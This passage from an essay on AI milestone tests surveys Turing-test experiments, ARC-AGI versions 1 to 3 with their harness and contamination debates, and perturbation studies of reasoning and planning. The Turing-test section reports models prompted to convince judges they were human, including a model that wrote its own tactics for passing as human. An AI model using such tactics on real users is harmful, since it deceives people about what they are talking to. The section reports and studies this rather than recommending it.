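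The 30% figure was easy to exploit. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London announced a pass because a third of the judges had taken the chatbot Eugene Goostman for a person. Its persona was a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its poor English and ignorance. Kocijan and colleagues cite it as a clearly unintelligent winner.

Jones and Bergen (2026) used a stricter test in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They first circulated their results in 2025. Judges used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI system at once for up to five minutes, then said which one was human. If judges can't tell the two apart, they should pick the machine as the human about half the time. The participants were 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 workers recruited through Prolific, an online service. Each played eight rounds, four as judge and four as the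 human witness, for 1,023 games in total.

Every language model received a prompt that described the game and told it to convince the judge that it was human. Some also received a persona to adopt, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the experiment included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The figures show how often judges picked the machine as the human:

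| System | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1 without a persona passed overall by Turing's own figure of 30%, though not with the undergraduates. They needed the persona to pass by the 50% standard. With it, GPT-4.5 did significantly better than the people it competed against in both groups. The evidence for LLaMa-3.1 is weaker, because its pass means only that judges did not do significantly better than guessing. With 108 undergraduate games, its true rate among undergraduates could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 55%.

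Jones and Bergen ran 396 more games, all fifteen minutes long, to find out whether judges just needed more time. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. Judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa-3.1 56% and ELIZA 17%.

Researchers wrote the model's persona, which raises the question of whether they or the model passed. Bergen told Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out what that would take. In a Finnish experiment, Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their test to a model and asked it to write the prompt itself. They gave this prompt to ChatGPT 5.2, adding only an instruction to match the length of the person's answer. Their preregistered prediction was that Finnish judges would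 catch the model, because it had seen less Finnish in training and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a good deal from the written language.

The judges did no better than chance. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. The sample is small enough that judges who are normally right twice as often as they are wrong could have produced this result by bad luck. The test also included no weak chatbot like ELIZA to confirm that the judges could catch any machine at all. Still, the instructions the model wrote for itself on how to pass as human were evidently good. They included using incomplete sentences, forgetting details, and avoiding lists and balanced arguments.

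Judges in both experiments mostly paid attention to things other than intelligence. In Jones and Bergen's first two studies, judges asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games, and much more often made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions. In the Finnish experiment, 23 assessments mentioned colloquial language, always as a sign that the writer was human. Of these, 2 were right and 15 were wrong, because the colloquial answer usually came from the model.

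Jones and Bergen argue that a machine can't win by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than half the people it meets. Segersven and Henttonen's Finnish results count against this. Judges who went by a witness's language did worse than chance, while those who looked for signs of a personal life, or probed the known weaknesses of language models, were right more often than wrong. This suggests that the model passed largely because many judges relied on a cue it could fake.

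GPT-4o's score is perhaps the best reason not to read the test as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4o can program, translate and solve mathematical problems, and ELIZA can do none of these, yet judges picked the two as human about equally often. The persona helped GPT-4.5 partly by hiding what it could do. Of the reasons judges gave, one of the best predictors of a correct verdict was that a witness lacked knowledge an AI would have. Unlike Deep Blue, the models that passed have many other abilities, but the evidence for those comes from outside the test. Bergen thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

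### When critics move the goalposts

After each of these results, somebody said that the test had never shown intelligence. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), the Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott admitted that he had told his students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He noted that many people were now rushing to give assurances that Deep Blue was not intelligent and that its victory had no bearing on the future of AI. People in the field call this habit the AI effect. Hofstadter had described it in the same book as his chess forecast, and credited the programmer Larry Tesler with the maxim that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a 2023 review of comparisons between brains and neural networks, likewise states that once machines matched people in fields such as games, the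 question of human similarity shifted elsewhere.

Sceptics are accused of moving the goalposts, setting a new test each time they lose one, so that nothing could ever change their minds. A good reply starts from Hofstadter's claim that only a general intelligence could beat anyone at chess. When Deep Blue beat the world champion, either it was a general intelligence or the claim was false. Deep Blue could only play chess, so the claim was false, and Hofstadter was right to drop it. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* makes the same point with arithmetic. People need their minds to add numbers, but nobody concludes that a calculator has a mind, only that arithmetic can be done without one.

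The reply depends on independent evidence that the machine lacks generality. That evidence was overwhelming for Deep Blue, but a sceptic has to produce some for a language model that converses, programs and passes examinations. Arguing that a task can't have needed intelligence because a machine did it assumes that the machine isn't intelligent, which is the point in dispute. McDermott used Hofstadter's own image against this kind of reasoning when he remarked that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

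Each claim that is refuted weakens the next one of the same form, even if its supporters drop it. This is easy to overlook when people forget that anyone made the earlier claim. Kocijan and colleagues write that people did not believe chess and Go to be essential to an intelligent agent, since most people don't excel at them. That is a fair point about necessary milestones, but Hofstadter had offered chess as a sufficient one.

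One way to tell an honest correction from a moved goalpost is to check whether the critic stated the new requirement before a machine met the old one. Once a system exists, anyone can pick something it does badly and call it essential. The system is then bound to fail, and its failure is not evidence of how far off AGI is. If the critic stated the requirement earlier, it was a real prediction that the system could have met.

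| Test and date of pass | Further requirement | When someone proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, 1997 | Go, as a sign of real intelligence | July 1997, after the pass |
| Winograd schemas, 2019 | Explaining the answer | 2013, before |
| Winograd schemas, 2019 | Free-form answers about long texts | 2022, after |
| Turing test, 2025 | Evidence of how the machine produces its answers | 1981, before |
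| Turing test, 2025 | Interviews lasting hours | 2002, before |

The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that Go would be harder to program than chess, so people did not make up its difficulty later to protect human pride. But Johnson offered Go as a sign of real intelligence only after machines had won at chess.

The main objection to the Turing test predates GPT-4.5's pass by decades. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stored a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a given length and looked each one up. It would pass with no intelligence of its own. A critic who has always agreed with Block can dismiss GPT-4.5's pass without changing their standard. One objection in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, a forum discussion of the 2025 result, was that nobody should say AI has passed until it does so under other conditions. Whether that is fair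 depends on the conditions. Two-hour interviews, for example, were already among the terms of a 2002 bet between Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil.

The dates show whether a critic has been consistent, but not whether the requirement is a good one. Kocijan and colleagues called for longer and more open-ended tests only after their own had failed, but they may well be right about what a test of common sense needs, and they said plainly that their earlier view was mistaken. The comparison also has to be between statements by the same person, because in a large field someone will always have asked for more. Hofstadter reversed himself on chess and admitted it, but he had put his doubts about Winograd schemas in writing eight years before a machine came close to the human score.

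## ARC-AGI: a test built around one missing ability

Hofstadter and Levesque each picked a task that seemed to need general intelligence. François Chollet instead started with a definition of intelligence, skill-acquisition efficiency, and built a test to fit it. He released the test in 2019 with his paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* and called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. He and his colleagues at ARC Prize have since released two harder versions, each as machines approached the human score. Together, the tests provide a seven-year record of one milestone claim, along with their makers' predictions.

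### A puzzle made to measure learning

ARC-AGI-1 is meant to stop a system from succeeding through practice alone. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old puzzles does not give the answer to a new one. The solver sees only a handful of examples, too few for ordinary statistical learning. The rules draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge, which nearly everyone has, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. If two test-takers start with about the same knowledge and see the same few examples, a difference in their scores should come mostly from how well they turn those examples into a new skill.

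Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, showing before and after a change, and a last grid for the solver to change in the same way. The invented puzzle below is much smaller and easier than the real ones, which use ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. B is a blue cell, R is a red one, and a dot is an empty one.

```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test

Before    B . .         . B .         R B .
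          B . .         R . .         . . B
          . . .         . . .         . . .

After     . . B         . B .           ?
          . . B         . . R
          . . .         . . .
```

From Example 1 alone, the rule could be to slide every coloured cell two places to the right, or to flip the whole grid from left to right. Example 2 rules out sliding, because the blue cell in the middle column stays where it is, as it would if the grid were flipped. Flipping the test grid gives ". B R" in the top row and "B . ." in the second. The solver has learned a rule from two examples and applied it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve a real ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize paper that introduced the third version of the test.

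Chollet did not think that making language models larger would give them this ability. In an August 2024 keynote, posted online as *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, he attributed apparent progress in their weak areas to superficial, brittle fixes. In another talk, summarised in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. He thought machines could acquire the ability another way, by searching for a new program to fit each new problem, with neural networks guiding the search.

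### ARC-AGI-1: five years of failure and a sudden pass

For a long time, the scores supported François Chollet's view. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. GPT-4.5, though far larger than the early models, reached only about 10%, while people consistently score above 95%.

In a 2020 contest, the winning program solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute force, trying combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Its score was four times what GPT-4o achieved four years later. Nobody would call that program intelligent, so about a fifth of the scale did not measure what Chollet wanted to measure. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that ARC Prize dealt with this in the second version by removing the puzzles that brute force could solve.

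In the 2024 contest, entrants reached 53.5% with test-time training, which means training a network further on each puzzle's examples before it answers. In December 2024, OpenAI tested o3, a model that works through long chains of reasoning before replying. It scored 75.7% within ARC Prize's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In an announcement that the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes, Chollet called this a surprising and important jump and said everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating.

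Whether o3 refuted Chollet depends on what he was ruling out. ARC Prize reports that language models without this extra reasoning step still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in 2026, so he was right that training ever larger models on text would not be enough. His broader claim that LLMs cannot get to AGI is harder to assess. Willison wondered whether o3 still counted as an LLM, since it clearly did more than predict the next word. But OpenAI had built it on a language model, and someone who heard the August keynote would hardly have expected such a score four months later. o3 counts against the broader claim unless "LLM" excludes models with the reasoning that companies were already adding.

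Chollet also said in December 2024 that passing ARC-AGI-1 was not the same as reaching AGI. He pointed out that o3 still failed some very easy puzzles, and said the next version of the test might reduce o3's score to under 30%.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the trouble with a familiar format

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same kind of grids but harder rules, usually two or more combined. ARC Prize tried the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people and kept only those that people could solve, though they took about five minutes on average. GPT-4.5 scored zero. Chollet's prediction held by a wide margin, as o3 scored 1–2%.

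Scores rose faster this time. The best entry in the 2025 contest, from a team at Nvidia, reached 24% with a small model. ARC Prize's *Results*, a running list of official scores, shows Claude Fable 5 at 89.2% in June 2026 and GPT-5.6 at 92.5% in July, sixteen months after the test appeared. In November GPT-6.2 reached 95.8%. By then several models had scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

ARC Prize does not take all of this at face value. It had kept the scoring puzzles secret, so models could not simply recall the answers. But the secret puzzles resembled the published ones, and a developer could exploit that resemblance:

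1. Ask a model to invent new puzzles in the same style.
2. Have it solve them, and check the answers automatically.
3. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
4. Repeat, for millions of puzzles if necessary.

After enough rounds, almost any secret puzzle will be close to one the model has trained on, so the model will have little to learn during the test. The Nvidia team openly used artificial puzzles in this way. ARC Prize cites a run by Gemini 3 Deep Think as evidence that the big companies' models had also been exposed to the format. The model received the grids as plain numbers, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. In its reasoning, the model nevertheless called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC-AGI assigns to those numbers.

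The colours show that Gemini had seen ARC-AGI material, but not how much or whether anyone at Google intended it. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, so a model could pick up the colour code from a web page. ARC Prize leaves open whether developers deliberately trained models for the tests. Either way, a high score on ARC-AGI-2 became weaker evidence that a model could learn something unfamiliar.

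### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

For the third version, released in March 2026, ARC Prize hired game developers and replaced its static puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and makes one move at a time by pressing a key or clicking a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the player what the controls do or what counts as winning. One game has a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player extends, retracts and rotates coloured mechanisms.

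Each game has several levels. The first works as an easy tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned. A player therefore has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan, whereas someone solving a grid puzzle gets all the relevant information at once.

ARC Prize also tried to make practice less useful. It published only 25 of the games, and made those easier than the secret ones, with different mechanics. To check that two games were distinct, its developers tested whether a single program that solved both could be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games probably had too much in common.

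The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of actions the AI takes to complete it, then in essence:

level score = (h ÷ a)²

With a baseline of 10 actions, a system that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the baseline. Later levels carry more weight, and only moves in the game count as actions, not thinking. The scoring was meant to penalise systems that find a solution by trying everything.

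At launch, no model reached 1%. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* reports complaints that squaring the ratio was harsh and that a system got no credit for using fewer actions than people. One critic, who posts as scaling01, said the method was designed to produce low scores.

ARC Prize revised its paper in April. Under the revised rules, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, and a system gets some credit for beating it, up to a ratio of 1.15. In the March version, the best launch score was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In the April version, it was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6, with Gemini at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%.

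Squaring does lower scores, as the critics said, but the scores were this low mainly because the models barely completed any levels. Runs stop at five times the baseline, so a completed level earns at least 4%, or 20% without squaring. Squaring therefore shrinks a total by a factor of five at most, and Opus 4.6 would have scored no more than 2.5% without it.

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public, with ten people trying each game, and accepted a game if at least two of them finished it. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person could solve them all. The human baseline also leaves out everyone who got stuck on a level. It describes the middle of the successful players, who may be a small and able minority on the hardest levels.

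### From under 1% to 99.9%

Lukas Donkers, the first game developer ARC Prize hired for ARC-AGI-3, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that only a system built on a completely new paradigm would saturate the test. He doubted that a big lab could do it with money and computing power, and thought the winner might not even use backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks.

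Results from the first few months seemed to support him. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. In July GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the line on the chart would predict saturation by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% two weeks later. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness.

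The line on the chart was a better guide than Donkers's view of what neural networks can do. His forecast about architecture is harder to judge, because OpenAI has disclosed little about how Astra works, but a big laboratory did succeed within six months of the launch. A score below 1% was evidence that the models available in March lacked the ability, but it was almost no use for predicting how long that would remain true.

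### Why one model got two scores

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next. Its only input is what the surrounding software, called the harness, sends with each request. In a game that takes hundreds of moves, each move is a new request, so the harness controls what information from earlier moves the model receives.

ARC Prize's Standard harness gives the model the current state of the game and any notes it wrote for itself on earlier turns, but discards its private reasoning after every move. If the model worked out on move 40 that a lever opens a door but didn't write this down, it has to work it out again. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it carries the private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses the conversation when it grows too long.

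ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs for the 55 semi-private games, the ones it uses to test commercial models:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
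| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly affected the score. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none than it did on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The no-effort run would have had little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain presumably came from keeping a longer record of the game. The adapter runs also cost less, because the model did not have to keep rebuilding its understanding.

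OpenAI advertised the higher figure, 99.9%, and its *GPT-6 Astra* claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". Many people compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on that harness. The Next Web had made the same mistake in its own launch coverage.

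Sources disagree about how exclusive the adapter is. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* calls it proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while The Next Web says it relies on documented features that any developer can call. Both accounts can be right if OpenAI's features are open to its customers but work only with its own models. Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, had made a similar distinction in the spring. He objected to human ingenuity in the prompt or the surrounding code, but accepted anything a company offers to all its customers and did not design for the test.

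The Standard harness gives every model the same conditions, so it is better for tracking progress from one model to the next. The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because a person playing the games remembers the previous move without writing it down, and the human participants had no notepad. ARC Prize maintains that a future AGI should manage on the Standard harness too. That is a reasonable demand, but the Standard harness tests note-taking along with learning.

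The results page does not list which harness produced each figure, but some can be worked out. The adapter was new in September, so earlier scores must come from the minimal set-up. Astra's 99.95% must come from an adapter run, since its best Standard score was 62.7%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% | Standard |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Standard |
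| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | Provider Adapter |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.44% | not stated |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | not stated |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | not stated |

The score column overstates how much the models improved between July and September, because part of the rise came from a change of harness. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30% in July, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built. The model evidently had some of the ability before the official scores showed it.

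A good harness was not always enough for earlier models, though. Before the launch, ARC Prize asked outside researchers to build harnesses around a few of the games, then tried the harnesses on others. With one harness, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness's builders had supplied a strategy that suited some games, and the model could not find its own strategy for the rest.

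### The prediction about efficiency

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even when an AI eventually solved a game, it would probably still need far more actions to explore it than a person would. Efficiency of this kind is close to the core of Chollet's theory of intelligence.

The prediction failed when Astra, with the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize reported this itself. It found that brute-force programs do waste actions, but it had not anticipated that the leading models would either fail to understand a game or understand it and then play about as efficiently as people.

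Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It wrote down the objects, their positions and the rules in a compact code it had invented, and planned sequences of moves in the same code. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Gary Marcus (2026) welcomed this as vindication of his long-held view that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He added that nobody yet knows how robust the capability is.

Even so, Astra has not matched people on the full measure proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. The action count covers only experience within the game. It excludes the planning Astra does between moves and its training, which no human player could match in a lifetime.

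Astra is also expensive to run. The best adapter run cost about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human participants about $12.78 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. Astra learns a new game in fewer actions than the typical successful person, but it needs much more of nearly everything else. The action count will impress someone who cares how quickly a system can pick up an unfamiliar task at work, but Chollet's definition requires counting the other resources too.

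### Whether developers trained for the games

In a February 2026 post quoted on Hacker News, before ARC-AGI-3 was out, Chollet said he expected saturation in "about one year". He added that scores would rise fast if the big laboratories targeted the test directly, as he said they had done with ARC-AGI-2.

Developers could not have trained on the secret games unless the games had leaked, but they could have made thousands of similar games and trained on those. Kamradt says that ARC Prize always asks companies whether and how they trained for its tests, but its analysis of Astra does not include an answer from OpenAI.

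Indirect evidence is mixed. If OpenAI had mainly coached the model for games, its gains should be concentrated there. Astra scored 61 at launch on the testing company Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, while its like-for-like score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. That looks like a narrow improvement. But Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Astra came clearly first among 267 models on the research group Epoch AI's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. An index made up of knowledge, coding and reading tasks might also miss a real improvement in exploring and planning.

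Comparing scores across formats is more informative, because a general ability to learn new things should carry over to a new format and practice at the old one should not. o3 fell from at least 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 to 1–2% on ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month. In October, Inception's Mercury 3 Preview scored 61.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.17% on ARC-AGI-3. These drops suggest that each high score depended partly on the format. But some drop is inevitable, because ARC Prize designs every version around what current systems do badly, and ARC-AGI-3's games require exploration that the grid puzzles did not.

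The secret games have different mechanics from the published ones, and Astra had to discover the rules of each as it played. Even if it learned to do this through coaching on thousands of practice games, it still acquired a skill that carries over to games it has never seen. It would then be unclear whether the skill carries over to anything other than turn-based games on a coloured grid. A person who has played puzzle games since childhood has a similar advantage, and ARC Prize did not exclude such people from its human tests.

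### What the makers had said a pass would mean

In the spring of 2026, Donkers said that saturating the benchmark would not mean AGI had arrived, but that as long as it stood unsolved, one could be "very confident that we don't have AGI". On this view, solving the benchmark is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Kamradt made the falsifiable claim that there was no AGI, since people could solve the games and AI could not. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports Chollet as saying that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, which is a weaker claim than the one in the article's title.

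ARC Prize kept to this position in September, when it called Astra's result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalization but said that it was not claiming AGI. Its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling it AGI was lacking. ARC Prize had stated the limits of the test months before anyone passed it, so it cannot fairly be accused of moving the goalposts.

The rule protects its authors rather well, because a failure supports the view that AGI has not arrived and a pass doesn't count against it. Kamradt's claim was falsifiable only in that its premise, that AI cannot solve the games, could become false. Once AI could solve them, ARC Prize lost its reason to be confident that AGI had not arrived, and Knoop argued instead that there was no evidence that it had. This is a weaker position than the one Donkers described in the spring, although it may well be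 correct.

ARC Prize gives a separate reason to think something is still missing. The games are small, their rules never involve chance, and each has a definite goal that its designer chose. Most of what people do has none of these features. This limited what any score on ARC-AGI-3 could show, even before Astra played.

### Chollet's dates and the fourth version

Chollet has moved his estimate of when AGI will arrive closer as the scores have risen. He used to put it about ten years away, and in 2025 he shortened that to about five. By the spring of 2026 his estimate was the early 2030s, close to the same date. That estimate probably comes from his interview on Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026), a podcast about his work and the launch of ARC-AGI-3. Pixel Magazine reports that after Astra's result he said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted,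 and he brought his forecast forward again.

The factor of two fits his forecast for the test, since he expected saturation to take about a year and it took between six and seven months from his post in February. It is less clear how far this should shift a date for AGI. He says the speed depended on how hard the laboratories targeted the games, so a fast rise may partly reflect how much they wanted a good score.

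Case and Danger say that ARC-AGI-4's theme is open-ended innovation, but that ARC Prize has released no official material for it. ARC Prize itself says only that it is exploring how to evaluate such innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the systems that come after it. It had signalled this direction before Astra existed, when it wrote in the paper introducing ARC-AGI-3 that machines able to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were well out of reach.

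A test of innovation will be hard to build the way the first three versions of ARC-AGI were. Their designers knew the answers or goals in advance, so a program can score attempts, but open-ended work has no such answer. Donkers's rule also depended on games that ordinary people could solve without training. It would no longer apply if ARC-AGI-4 required something most people can't do, as the proposals for a Nobel-worthy discovery do.

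## Controlled experiments on reasoning, planning and world models

ARC Prize looks for a missing ability by inventing tasks that no system has seen before. Other researchers take a task that a model already does well and make a change, called a perturbation, that should not matter to anyone with the ability. For example, they might replace the apples in an addition problem with pears. If the model's score falls, the model was probably relying on the original wording.

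A perturbation test compares a model's accuracy on the original items with its accuracy on changed versions. A drop can come from the model's dependence on the feature that changed, from chance, since models give different answers from run to run, or from a change that makes the task harder for everybody. People, for example, get more sums wrong when the numbers are larger. The best experiments therefore include a comparison, such as people doing both versions or a program known to solve the task by a general method. A steady score shows only that the model doesn't depend on the feature that changed.

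### Recombining familiar parts

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pointed out that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They called this systematicity, and it is what one would expect if the mind builds thoughts from reusable parts according to rules. A neural network might learn one sentence and not the other, depending on its training. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that networks could not explain human thought unless they merely implemented a system of symbols and rules. They were arguing about theories of the mind, but their argument also suggests the milestone claim that AGI needs systematic composition and that ordinary neural networks lack it.

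Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested in 2018 whether neural networks can use a newly learned word in familiar kinds of phrases. Their dataset, SCAN, pairs about 20,000 simple commands with the actions that carry them out, such as "walk twice" with WALK WALK. They trained networks on the word "jump" by itself and on other verbs in many combinations, then tested them on "jump twice" and similar commands. A person who understands "walk twice" and learns the word "jump" can understand "jump twice" without further teaching. The networks got about 1% right. When Lake and Baroni instead held back commands at random, so that every word had appeared in many combinations during training, the networks scored above 99%.

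In 2023 the same two researchers reported that a standard type of network could pass if they changed its training. They used meta-learning, which means training a system on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning. In outline:

1. Invent a tiny language in which, say, "dax" means a red circle, "lug" means a blue one and "fep" means "three times".
2. Show the network a few phrases with their meanings, such as "dax fep" for three red circles.
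3. Ask for the meaning of a new combination, such as "lug fep".
4. Correct the network and start again with a language in which the words mean something else.

Memorising meanings doesn't help here, so the network has to learn how to combine them. People solved about 80% of these puzzles, and the network did about as well and made similar mistakes. It also solved the "jump" test almost perfectly, but still failed when the correct output was longer than any in its training.

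Lake and Baroni built no symbols or rules into the network, so systematic composition doesn't require something other than a neural network. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn can say that the network learned to implement a symbol system. That may be true, but the argument is then about how to describe networks and no longer limits what they can do.

The failure on longer outputs has been more persistent. In 2023 Nouha Dziri and colleagues suggested that language models cannot compose functions, that is, feed the result of one operation into the next. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested three reasoning models on chains of such operations. The model starts with a small number, multiplies it by another, adds a third, and repeats these steps on the result. Accuracy was high for short chains and fell smoothly as they lengthened. A model that could not compose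 functions at all would fail after two or three steps, so these models were limited by how long a chain they could complete without an error.

### The same problem in other words

For GSM-Symbolic (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 questions from a popular benchmark of arithmetic problems for schoolchildren into templates, then varied the names and numbers. The strongest models' scores hardly changed, while some small models lost several percentage points.

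A second change, adding an irrelevant remark to each problem, lowered scores more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Scores fell by 17.5 points for OpenAI's o1-preview, then among the best reasoning models, and by more than 60 for the weakest model. Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that the models were matching patterns from training rather than reasoning.

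School problems seldom mention a number for no reason, so a reader might assume that Oliver throws the small kiwis away. Without testing people on the same questions, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from this convention. Later models reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*), so whatever caused the kiwi mistakes did not keep them at the level of school arithmetic. However, an Olympiad doesn't test whether a model ignores irrelevant details.

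The record is clearer for planning, because researchers have applied much the same perturbation to successive models. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University built PlanBench, whose best-known task is Blocksworld. The solver must rearrange stacks of lettered blocks into a given configuration. It can hold only one block at a time and can't pick up a block that has another on top of it.

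The group also made a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the same rules but renames terms arbitrarily, so that "pick up" becomes "attack", for example. According to *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), the aim of such a test is to find out whether models rely on common-sense knowledge when they plan. Changing the names doesn't affect a program that plans by manipulating symbols.

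GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and under 5% of the renamed ones. In 2024, o1-preview solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026), Kambhampati's group thought the early results showed that models retrieved plans approximately and could not produce correct ones unaided because they had no internal world model.

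Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, repeated the experiment on much harder tasks. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most 5 blocks and need at most 16 steps. Theirs have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to over 1,000 steps. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains, including deliveries and lifts, and replaced every name with a random string. Software checked each plan. For comparison, they gave classical planning programs half an hour per task. The figures, from an updated version of their paper that covers 2026 models, are tasks solved out of 360:

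| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

Renaming cut GPT-4.1's score to zero, GPT-5's by about a quarter, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 6%, a drop small enough that much of it could be due to chance. The original names still help most of these models, but renaming no longer brings the best models close to failure, as it did in 2023.

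Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning and found that it regularly recognised the puzzles behind the random strings in four domains, including Blocksworld, and never in the other four. It lost seven tasks in each group, whereas it should have done much worse in the second if recognition explained its success.

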